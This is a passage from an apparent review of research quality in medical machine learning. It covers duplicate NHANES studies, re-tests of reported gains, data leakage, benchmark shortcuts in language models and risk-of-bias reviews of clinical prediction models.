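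The number of papers also makes false positives a problem. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real link, is below 0.05. Someone who tests 700 variables with no real link to depression should therefore expect about 35 significant results by chance. Researchers who run many tests normally apply a stricter threshold, but 28 teams that each publish one test on depression have no reason to think of their tests as part of a series.

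Suchak and colleagues treated those 28 papers as one series and applied a correction called Benjamini–Yekutieli. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by

number of tests × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) / rank

which for 28 tests is about 110 / rank. Inflammatory bowel disease, ranked 13th with a *p*-value of 0.002, comes out at 0.017 and passes. Muscle mass, tied for 14th and 15th with 0.008, comes out at 0.059 and fails. In all, 13 of the 28 links survived.

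The result depends heavily on the choice of correction, so the other 15 may still be true. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg version leaves out the sum in brackets and would have kept all 28, since every published *p*-value was already below 0.05. The stricter version is defensible because it allows for tests that are related to one another, as these are. The bigger unknown is how many null results went unpublished. If there were 92, making 120 tests in total, the common version would also keep only 13. Suchak and colleagues admit that nobody knows the right number of tests to correct for.

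They found more direct signs of selective analysis in authors' choice of survey years. Fourteen papers studied an index of inflammation, and only four used all the available years. Two papers linked this index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave years out, but when authors don't give any, readers can't tell whether the authors tried other periods first.

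### The part played by AI writing tools

Maupin and colleagues looked for repeated studies, meaning papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same national population. They found 411 between January 2021 and July 2025. The yearly count rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. One pairing, of a diet and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease, appeared six times in a single year.

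The team tested whether AI could help produce such duplicates by asking chatbots to reword three published papers and then altering the numbers. Each manuscript took about two hours. A leading plagiarism detector found no single source that matched more than 5% of any manuscript, the level at which editors would normally look more closely. This shows that the method is easy, but not that the 411 papers were produced this way. Some duplicates may have been written independently, since many reached journals at nearly the same time.

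The timing suggests that chatbots accelerated an existing trend. The yearly number of one-factor papers had already risen about eightfold when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and free software for extracting and analysing NHANES data was already available. Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced manuscripts, and say different incentives in China may explain the change in authors. They can't tell from the papers alone which ones came from a mill.

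Other datasets have attracted similar work. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes a proliferation of weak genetic studies based on UK Biobank, a British health database. Researchers have to apply for access to UK Biobank, so requiring an application doesn't seem to be enough to prevent weak studies. The guidelines also raise the question of whether papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease estimates count as original. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) notes reports that formulaic NHANES manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and a few publishers have begun to restrict them.

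Few of these papers would suit a machine learning conference, because most use standard statistics and none needs a new method. Their authors have an incentive to publish many papers but not to invent algorithms, and they still produce a lot of work that helps few patients. A conference that stopped favouring new methods could have the same problem if researchers' employers kept judging them by how many papers they publish.

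### AI tools and the range of topics

The largest study of research topics covers the natural sciences as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six fields, including medicine and biology but excluding computer science. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and identified about 311,000 that used AI, from older statistical learning methods to chatbots.

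To measure breadth, the team represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal batches of AI and non-AI papers and compared the diameter of the region each batch covered. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

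Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, and junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools.

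The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like that much. Some of the gap may come from wording, because abstracts that all mention neural networks will look alike to a program even if one is about kidneys and another about earthquakes. Most of the evidence also predates chatbots, which don't need a large dataset in the way older methods do. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites these findings but still describes the net effect of AI on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous.

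Hao and colleagues' most relevant finding for health is that the availability of data mattered a lot to the clustering. They found almost no relationship between how much researchers used AI on a topic and whether that topic was already popular, highly cited or favoured by funders. These results agree with the lung cancer comparison and are based on far more papers.

### Privacy, cost and access

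Researchers also have reasons unrelated to careers for reusing the same data. Hospitals can't simply publish patients' records, and removing enough detail to protect privacy may make the records less useful. Landau and Kiryati (2019), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, list legal and ethical limits, commercial conflicts and dependence on busy doctors as reasons why people describe researchers in the field as "data starved". Koch and colleagues, who criticize concentration, concede that only a few institutions can afford to build a large dataset or have medical records to put in it. Sharing also lets people without access to a hospital's records contribute. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that anyone in any country can download NHANES immediately, which has made many good studies possible as well as the formulaic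 ones.

Reasons such as privacy explain why there are few health datasets better than they explain how researchers choose among them. Koch and colleagues found that machine learning research as a whole is heavily concentrated on a few datasets, even though privacy doesn't prevent the sharing of most translation or object recognition data. Privacy also can't explain why CheXpert became popular and PadChest didn't.

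Rewards probably matter more for the choice of dataset. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined five years of papers at MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, and found that those using public data received roughly 60% more citations than those using private data, even after allowing for open access and shared code. Well-known groups may be more likely to use public data, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Expectations about dataset size also favor public data. Landau and Kiryati found that the median dataset size in MICCAI papers grew three- to tenfold from 2011 to 2018, depending on the type of scan. A student whose local hospital can offer 300 scans may decide that reviewers will be more convinced by a public dataset with many thousands, even if the hospital's patients are more like the people her model is meant for.

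Slow access and career pressure also make each other worse, so it may not be possible to say how much of the problem each causes. Suppose a hospital takes nine months to approve a request to use its X-rays for research. A statistician on its permanent staff can do other work in the meantime, but the wait can lead a doctoral student who needs a paper by the next deadline to choose a thesis topic with data she can get sooner. Faster approval would help her, as would a department that didn't judge students by how many papers they publish.

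## Re-tests of reported gains in medical machine learning

When many researchers use the same few datasets, others can check their results. Several groups have done so using competition records, published tables or models they retrained. Many of the gains they examined were too small to distinguish from chance, or came from an unfair comparison or a flaw in the data, though some held up.

### Competitions with a hidden test set

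Kaggle competitions are useful for re-testing reported gains because the organisers hide part of the test data from entrants. Entrants see their scores on a public test set during the competition, but the organisers choose the winner by scores on a private one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the two scores for entries in eight medical imaging competitions. Five were about detecting or diagnosing disease, and three about segmentation, which is outlining a structure in an image.

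Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark with evaluation noise. They measured that noise by how much the change in score between the public and private test sets varied from entry to entry. They used this variation rather than the average change because harder patients in the private set would lower every entry's score by about the same amount.

The noise was larger than the winner's lead in five of the eight competitions, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and prostate cancer. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothorax, scores dropped from the public set to the private set by more than the winner's lead, a sign that teams had tuned their methods to the public set. Varoquaux and Cheplygina class all six as cases of diminishing returns. In the other two, on COVID-19 and outlining nerves, the winner's lead was larger than the noise.

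These figures cover only the top entries in each table. Those entries may all be much better than earlier methods, even if nobody can tell which is best. In that case, a hospital could pick the simplest one and lose little.

### Why larger Alzheimer's studies report lower accuracy

Varoquaux and Cheplygina also combined 478 studies from six earlier reviews of machine learning for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, or the mild cognitive impairment that can precede it. The typical number of participants grew over the years, and the largest studies had more than a thousand. But larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, especially in predicting which patients with mild impairment will get worse, the question that matters most to doctors.

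The analysis doesn't show that more data harms a model, because it compares different studies, and small studies can report higher accuracy for other reasons. To show harm, researchers would have to train the same model on few patients and then on many, and test both versions on the same people.

Selective publication can make reported accuracy fall as studies get larger, even when all the models are equally good. Suppose every model is right for 70% of patients, and journals publish all large studies but small ones only if they report at least 75%. A study with 40 test patients has about a 31% chance of reaching 75% by luck, and the studies that do so report 78% on average. A study with 1,000 test patients will almost always report close to 70%.

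The patients may also differ. A small study can recruit clear-cut cases from one clinic, while a large one usually includes more of the variety that doctors see in practice. In that case, the large study's lower accuracy is more realistic. Among large studies, Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that later ones reported better accuracy than earlier ones, so the field made progress on the harder problem.

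### New designs against a well-tuned old one

In a competition, each team tunes its own entry, but researchers writing a paper usually run both their new method and the older one they compare it with, and they have more reason to tune the new one. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters when segmenting three-dimensional scans.

Isensee and colleagues used nnU-Net as their baseline. This program, released in 2018, automatically adjusts the settings of the older U-Net network to a new dataset. Researchers later claimed to beat U-Net with newer kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind chatbots) and Mamba, a more recent alternative. Isensee and colleagues trained 19 versions of old and new methods on six public datasets, with the same limit on computer memory. For each dataset, they trained on four-fifths of the cases and tested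 on the rest, doing this five times so that every case was tested once.

They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × overlap between the two outlines / (size of the first + size of the second)

The score is 100% when the program's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0% when the two don't overlap. The table gives results for the two largest datasets on which the methods clearly differed.

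| Method | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.0 | 88.6 | 9 |
| Enlarged nnU-Net | 88.7 | 89.7 | 66 |
| MedNeXt | 88.3 | 89.6 | 68 |
| CoTr (part transformer) | 84.6 | 88.0 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR (transformer) | 81.3 | 83.8 | 15 |
| U-Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 86.0 | 89.0 | 24 |

U-Mamba's designers added Mamba layers to an improved U-Net but compared it with a plain U-Net. When Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers, the scores barely changed, so the gain had come from the improved U-Net. The designers could have found this by running the same test before publication.

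MedNeXt, which borrows ideas from transformers but is not one, improved on the original nnU-Net on all six datasets but took more than seven times as long to train. An nnU-Net enlarged to use similar computing time did about as well as MedNeXt on the two datasets in the table.

The choice of dataset can hide whether a new method is better than existing ones. One popular dataset, BTCV, has only 30 scans, and a single method's score varied more between fifths of the data than scores varied between methods. On another dataset, BraTS, almost every method scored about 91%. Isensee and colleagues list several papers in which these two datasets made up at least half of the evidence for a new method's superiority.

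Some of the authors built nnU-Net, and they ran most of the rival methods inside their own software. Auto3DSeg, a rival program that had recently won several competitions, scored below the original nnU-Net in their tests, but they used it without manual tuning. Its developers could fairly reply that a skilled user would do better. Isensee and colleagues trained nearly all the networks from scratch, and they accept that transformers may catch up when researchers can first train them on larger collections of scans. The U-Mamba comparison is less open to these objections because the two versions differ only in the layers that are supposed to help.

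### Predictions from hospital records

*Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, by Bellamy, Celi and Beam, examined whether results had improved over time. They needed papers that had used the same patients, tasks and metrics, and found one suitable benchmark, based on MIMIC. About 190 papers had cited it, but only 19 had followed its set-up exactly.

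The benchmark's four tasks are to predict whether an intensive care patient will die, whether they will die in the next 24 hours, how long they will stay, and which of 25 disease groups they have. Bellamy and colleagues plotted the best result from each paper against its date. Over about three years, none of the four trend lines differed significantly from flat.

The researchers also compared neural networks with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. For deaths overall, logistic regression averaged 0.834 and a common type of neural network 0.850, a difference that could be due to chance. For deaths in the next 24 hours, they averaged 0.870 and 0.898, a statistically significant difference. Neural networks were therefore better on some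 tasks, but the newer ones were not clearly better than the first.

The flat trends are weaker evidence than they look. Only three of the 19 papers predicted length of stay, too few to show a trend. Some authors wanted a model that was easier to interpret and were content to match earlier accuracy. Nobody knows how predictable deaths in intensive care are. Bellamy and colleagues point out that these deaths depend partly on what doctors and families decide, which a record of blood tests may not reveal.

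In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) worked around the shortage of comparable papers by having an AI coding agent re-create 12 algorithms first released between 2016 and 2025. The agent followed the same instructions and checks for each algorithm. They then trained all 12 on intensive care and hospital records from Boston and Chicago and tested them on 40 prediction tasks.

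The best algorithm used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and had been available for almost the whole period. Earlier researchers had usually given such trees a short list of measurements chosen by clinicians, and a model built that way did much worse. The best model used almost six million features from the Boston records, summarising every kind of entry over many lengths of time. This is real progress, but it came from presenting records to an old algorithm in a new way. A newer design did not guarantee a good result, since a transformer from 2025 was among the three worst in every group of tasks.

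Half of the tasks had no clinical purpose. They involved predicting whether a randomly chosen code would appear in a patient's record within a randomly chosen time. On the Boston data, the algorithm that did better on these tasks also did better on the clinical ones in 91% of comparisons between two algorithms. This supports Lawrence's argument that a test rig can be informative about an engine without resembling a road. However, results on individual clinical tasks differed from the average ranking more often than results on individual random tasks did, so a hospital would still need to test a model on its own problem.

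Pollet and McDermott did not consult the original developers, and they trained each model only once per task. McDermott also helped create both the winning algorithm and a neural network that came second in three of the four groups of tasks. Someone with no stake in either method needs to repeat their tests.

### How often a small lead is luck

Re-running methods takes a lot of computing, so it can cover only a small part of the literature. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) instead used published results to estimate how likely each claim was to be wrong. It covered all 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference that were mainly about segmentation or classification (assigning an image to a category such as healthy or diseased).

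More than 80% of these papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a statistical test. The median lead over the next-best method was one percentage point. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Whether a one-point lead means anything depends on how often the two methods are right about the same images. Suppose a new method is right on 81% of 500 test images, an old one is right on 80%, and both are right on 67%. The new method alone is then right on 70 images and the old one alone on 65, so the whole claim rests on a difference of five images. With *a* and *b* standing for these two counts, the probability that the old method is really at least as good is approximately the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below

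−(a − b) / √(a + b) = −5 / √135 = −0.43

which is 33%. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 7,300 test images. Christodoulou and colleagues' own simulations, which cover a range of cases, suggest that a one-point lead in classification needs a test set at least eight times the usual size.

The calculation was possible for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

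The probability that a single paper's claim is false can't exceed 50%, because the new method did score higher. Adding up the lowest and highest probabilities that the published thresholds allow gives an expected share of false claims of 19% to 38% for classification and 9% to 23% for segmentation. The 86% figure above is therefore not the share of claims that are false. Most of the claimed leads would be real, though many would be tiny.

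Papers rarely report how often two methods are right about the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets and from networks with different designs. A new method that adds one component to an old one probably agrees with it more often than two unrelated networks agree with each other. If both methods in the example were right on 78% of the images instead of 67%, the probability of a false claim would fall from 33% to 16%. The conclusions held when the team tried higher and lower levels of agreement. The calculation does not account for selective reporting, so if authors tried many variants and reported the best one, the probability of a false claim would be higher than estimated.

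### The same patient in training and test data

A larger test set doesn't help if the training set includes images of the same patients. If a man with pneumothorax has six chest X-rays during a week in hospital, and a program splits the collection at random by image, four of his X-rays might go into the training set and two into the test set. All six show the same ribs, the same old fracture and perhaps the same pacemaker. The model can score well on the two test images by matching these features to his training images and giving the same label, which won't work for a new patient. Putting all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this form of data leakage.

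*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that Yağış and colleagues divided brain scans into two-dimensional slices and split the slices at random between training and test sets. The resulting leakage inflated accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. The paper also cites a review by Wen and colleagues of neural networks for diagnosing Alzheimer's, in which more than half of the studies may have had leakage. That review is one of the six that Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined, so leakage may account for some of the high accuracies in their data.

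Researchers sometimes can't tell that the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, because whoever repackaged the data removed the patients' identifiers. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) traced a popular Kaggle collection of brain tumour images back to an earlier release, whose 3,064 images came from only 233 patients. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who was also in the training set.

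They then removed 460 test images that were near-copies of training images, and the average score of nine types of network changed by less than one percentage point. The experiment did not measure the effect of leakage from shared patients, because most of the remaining test images probably still showed patients from the training set. Vangala and colleagues gave a simple program only facts about each file, such as its size and dimensions, and it distinguished tumour images from healthy ones with 96% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The collection's compilers had taken tumour and healthy images from different sources, so a network could learn to recognise the source rather than the tumour.

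In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that reported leakage in their own area, with 294 affected studies in all. They sort the errors into eight types, from having no separate test set to testing on data from before the training period. One study predicted high blood pressure using data on blood pressure drugs, which patients usually take only after a diagnosis. The chest drains in pneumothorax images reveal the diagnosis in much the same way.

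By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies affected by leakage in 30 fields. It includes 39 of the 50 papers in a radiology review and 18 of the 122 in a brain imaging review. These counts can't be turned into a rate for medicine, because people tend to review a literature when they already suspect a problem. The reviews probably also missed many cases, since most reviewers read the papers without examining the code.

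Leakage can favour a new algorithm in practice, though it doesn't do so automatically, because it inflates the scores of old methods too. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four political science papers that had reported better predictions of civil war from complex models than from logistic regression. They found leakage in all four, and once they corrected it, the complex models were no longer substantially better.

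### Language models on medical questions

Chatbots and similar systems need a different kind of re-test, because their developers train them on much of the internet, possibly including the test questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on altered versions of multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image.

GPT-5's score on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 81% to 68% when the team removed the images, but its score on questions from *JAMA* fell only from 87% to 83%. High scores without the images may be legitimate, because a good doctor could also guess many diagnoses from the description. The team therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians considered impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 38% of them right without it, compared with 20% by chance. When the team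 replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, so the original wrong options had been helping it guess.

In another test, the researchers swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%, although the new images may have been harder to read. When they shuffled the options, GPT-5's score fell by six points without images, or ten questions out of 175, and rose by eight questions with images. Changes of that size could easily be chance, so this result is less convincing. Newer models did better than older ones even on the altered questions, which Gu and colleagues accept as real but modest progress.

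*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when they received no images. They often described the missing images in detail anyway. The team also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored every leading model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

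Some gains from medical training do hold up. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, and the medical versions did better on most datasets. One of its comparisons has the same weakness as U-Mamba's, since the medical version had also learned to reason step by step, unlike its base model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models over their base models. But a newer general model with no medical training had the best average, so even a real improvement over an older base model may be of little use to a hospital that can choose a newer general model.

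Small differences between leading models are as hard to interpret here as in imaging. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) used 1,000 medical questions to test ten models that handle both images and text, and found no statistically significant differences among the best.

### Novelty, small samples and training

The search for novelty best explains the unfair comparisons. Isensee and colleagues describe authors who give a new method extra training data or more computing power and then credit the improvement to its design. The published mistakes mostly favour the new method, whereas researchers who only lacked skill would sometimes tune the old method better than their own. Authors may work harder on their own methods, or papers in which the new method loses may seldom be published. In either case, the reward for a new method that wins is a likely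 cause.

Small test sets have more to do with cost than with publication incentives. A specialist has to outline every organ or tumour in a segmentation dataset by hand, which helps explain the median test set size of 62 images. Outlined scans would still be scarce if conferences stopped rewarding novelty. The Kaggle results also suggest that noise doesn't depend on academic rewards, because entrants were competing on rank and didn't need to present a new algorithm.

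Leakage seems to come mainly from gaps in researchers' training and from badly documented data. Kapoor and Narayanan's list includes studies in law, ecology and mining, where few careers depend on inventing algorithms. They don't attribute such errors to carelessness, and Narayanan has made several himself. Incentives probably affect how long the errors survive, because a leaky result looks like a breakthrough and checking someone else's data split earns little credit. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

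It is harder to tell why papers omit statistical tests. A researcher who knows how can run one in minutes, so those who don't either lack the training or see no benefit. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey of 410 popular computer science papers, only 15% of which used a statistical test, so the omission isn't limited to medicine. Of the papers that used one, 97% reported at least one significant result. That suggests selective reporting, though less strongly than it seems to, because a paper with several tests is counted even if only one was significant.

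Comparing papers that introduce a method with papers that only evaluate existing ones, on the same datasets, could separate these causes. If both kinds had leakage and small test sets equally often, poor training or scarce data would be the likelier cause. If the old methods did worse in papers that introduced a rival than in papers that didn't, the desire for the new method to win would be the likelier cause. The comparison would require rebuilding many published models. This used to be slow, but Pollet and McDermott's coding agents have made it much more practical.

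## Systematic reviews of clinical prediction models

Systematic reviews can cover far more of the medical literature than re-tests, because reviewers grade studies from what the papers report. Several large reviews examine clinical prediction models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition (diagnosis) or will develop one, get worse or die (prognosis). These reviews find serious weaknesses in most of the studies, and the kinds of weakness give some clues to the causes.

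### How reviewers find and grade studies

Reviewers normally start by registering a protocol that sets out the question, the databases they will search and the kinds of study they will include, so that they can't change these later to suit the results. The search usually returns thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Two people independently read the titles and abstracts, then the full text of whatever remains, and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. They then record details from every included study on a standard form.

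Many reviewers of prediction models grade the studies with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, which dates from 2019. Its 20 questions fall into four domains. The table paraphrases one question per domain from *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) and gives an invented example of how the student with the pneumothorax model could fail it.

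| Domain | Questions | Example | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | Did the researchers include and exclude the right patients? | She drops every X-ray that is hard to read |
| Predictors | 3 | Would doctors have this information when they use the model? | The model uses a test that doctors order only after the diagnosis |
| Outcome | 6 | Did someone determine the outcome without seeing the predictors? | The person who decides which patients had a pneumothorax has seen the model's inputs |
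| Analysis | 9 | Did enough patients have the outcome? | Only 30 of her patients have a pneumothorax |

Reviewers answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. A "no" usually puts the domain at high risk of bias, and one high-risk domain puts the whole study at high risk. This makes PROBAST a strict test. If a study had a 10% chance of failing each question independently, and reviewers treated every failure as serious, the chance of a high-risk rating would be

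1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88%. A high rating means that something in the study may have distorted its result, usually by making the model look better than it is. The rating doesn't estimate by how much, and a model with a high rating may still be useful.

### Chest scans in the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 is the best case study because hundreds of teams worked on it at once. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that introduced machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

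Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 records, or 2,150 after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 415 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 319 by reading the full texts. Excluding papers with poorly documented methods left 61, or 62 in the later journal version that Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models in these papers was of potential clinical use.

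That conclusion doesn't cover the 258 papers that Roberts and colleagues removed in the last step. Of the 215 that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), 61% did not properly explain how the authors chose the final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues say that removing a paper was not a judgement on its quality. They considered only the text, even when a paper's online code contained the missing details, and some of the removed papers had appeared in leading journals.

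Of the 61 remaining papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, and the other seven had an unclear risk. Only 13 reported an external validation, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly tested the model on data they had also used to train it.

The way public datasets were assembled made mistakes like this easy. About half of the papers used public data. Many of the collections let anyone upload an image without proof that the patient had COVID-19. People then merged several collections and released the result under a new name, creating what Roberts and colleagues call a "Frankenstein" dataset. A researcher can cause data leakage by training a model on one collection and testing it on another, unaware that the second contains the first.

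Merged data also let a model tell the sources apart instead of detecting the disease. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their ordinary pneumonia cases from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can score very well on such data by telling small ribcages from large ones. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and a co-worker removed the lungs from the images. A program could still identify an image's collection with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and it predicted COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing.

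As with the chest drains in pneumothorax images, external validation doesn't always expose this problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built like those in recent studies owed most of their performance to such shortcuts, which could also work on external data.

Some authors also compared their models with the PCR swab test while using the swab result to decide which patients counted as infected. This comparison is invalid because it makes the swab right by definition. A model that correctly finds an infection the swab missed is scored as wrong.

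### A living review of COVID-19 models

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), the other major COVID-19 review, covered models based on any kind of patient data. It was a living review, meaning the team kept updating it. The April 2020 update covered 66 models, all at high or unclear risk of bias. For the final update, which the *BMJ* published in 2022, the team screened 126,978 titles up to February 2021 and covered 731 models and validations.

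By then hospitals could easily test for the virus, so Wynants and colleagues concentrated on the 606 entries about prognosis, made up of 381 new models and 225 external validations of existing ones. They rated 545 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The low-risk entries were seven new models and 22 external validations, and all 22 came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre.

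Wynants and colleagues found eight models promising. Four are versions of QCovid, which estimates the risk that a member of the public will be admitted to hospital with COVID-19 or die of it, with separate versions for men and women. PRIEST helps emergency departments decide who needs care most urgently. The ISARIC4C Deterioration model and Carr's model predict which patients in hospital will get worse, and Xie's model predicts which will die. Wynants and colleagues still wanted independent teams to test all eight in more places, because new variants, vaccines and treatments can make any such model out of date.

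The reviewers looked at two kinds of accuracy. The C index measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is the same as the AUROC. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die. A model that predicted double each patient's true risk would have the same C index as one that predicted the true risks, but a doctor who relied on it would send too many people to intensive care. QCovid ranked people very well, with a C index of 0.93 for deaths, but at first it underestimated the danger to those at highest risk. Only 26% of the 606 entries included a calibration plot.

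The 22 validations at low risk of bias give a rough idea of how much models at high risk can overstate their performance. None had a C index above 0.78, and half were at 0.70 or below. Prognostic models in the April 2020 update had reported values from 0.85 to 0.99. The two sets of models only partly overlap, so the difference is not an exact measure of the drop. In the same 411 patients, Xie's model and an older emergency score called REMS both predicted in-hospital deaths with a C index of 0.76.

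Risk-of-bias ratings are little help in choosing between studies when nearly all of them get the same rating. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (2022) describes a project that tested COVID-19 models on pooled patient records. All the mortality models in the living review's second update had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, so the team excluded models only if they were based on images, suited the wrong kind of patient or had a high risk of bias in the participants domain.

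### Before the pandemic and since

Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed machine learning models published in 2018 and 2019 across all medical specialties. They screened a random tenth of the 24,814 articles their search returned and found 152 eligible studies. They excluded studies that used only regression, the conventional statistical approach, and studies that used machine learning to improve the reading of images. They rated 133 of the 152 new models and 15 of the 19 external validations at high risk of bias, or 87% overall. Given the sample size, the figure for the whole literature is probably between 81% and 91%.

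The most common fault, found in 56% of the new models, was too few patients with the outcome. Andaur Navarro and colleagues required at least ten such patients for each candidate predictor, meaning each variable the researchers considered using. A team considering 30 variables would need 300 patients who developed the condition, or 6,000 records if 5% of patients develop it. With fewer, a flexible model can learn coincidences in the data, such as three patients sharing a blood type and a bad outcome. In the COVID-19 review, the new models had a median of 74 patients with the outcome, enough for seven candidate predictors under this rule. Machine learning probably needs many more patients than the rule suggests.

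The newest reviews are narrower, and most of their results are no better. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care, Based on AI* (2025) rated nine of 15 studies at high risk of bias, six at unclear risk and none at low risk. *Risk prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) rated all 15 of its models at high risk, and *Risk prediction models for postoperative atrial fibrillation in patients with lung cancer* (2026) rated all its studies at high risk. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (2026), which covers diabetes prediction, was more favourable, rating about a third of studies at high risk, though only a few at low risk.

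These results can't show whether research has improved since 2019. Each review covers one subject, and a review from 2026 may include mostly older papers. Reviewers also apply PROBAST differently. The diabetes review rated a third of its studies at "moderate" risk, a grade that PROBAST doesn't have. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) rates any study without an external test as high risk, so it also reports its ratings without the question about external testing.

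*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the tool to cover both regression and AI models. It has 34 questions and assesses how well researchers built a model separately from how fairly they tested it, because a carelessly built model can still pass a fair test. The new version is hard to apply to older papers. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the original tool because many of the studies it reviewed lacked the details the new one asks for, so poor grades would mostly have reflected missing information. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) used ChatGPT to make preliminary PROBAST+AI judgements, which the reviewers then checked. If this proves reliable, it could make a review as broad as Andaur Navarro's much easier to repeat.

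### Language models and real patients

For language models, reviewers have examined the more basic question of whether researchers tested them on patients' data at all. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5%, or about 26, used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and invented case descriptions.

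In the studies Bedi and colleagues reviewed, the most common task was testing medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exams (44.5%). They repeat a comparison of this approach to deciding whether a car is fit for the road by giving it a multiple-choice test. Four studies examined taking clinical notes, three examined writing referrals and one examined assigning billing codes, although such paperwork takes up a lot of doctors' time. Almost all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 4.6% considered what it would take to use the model in practice.

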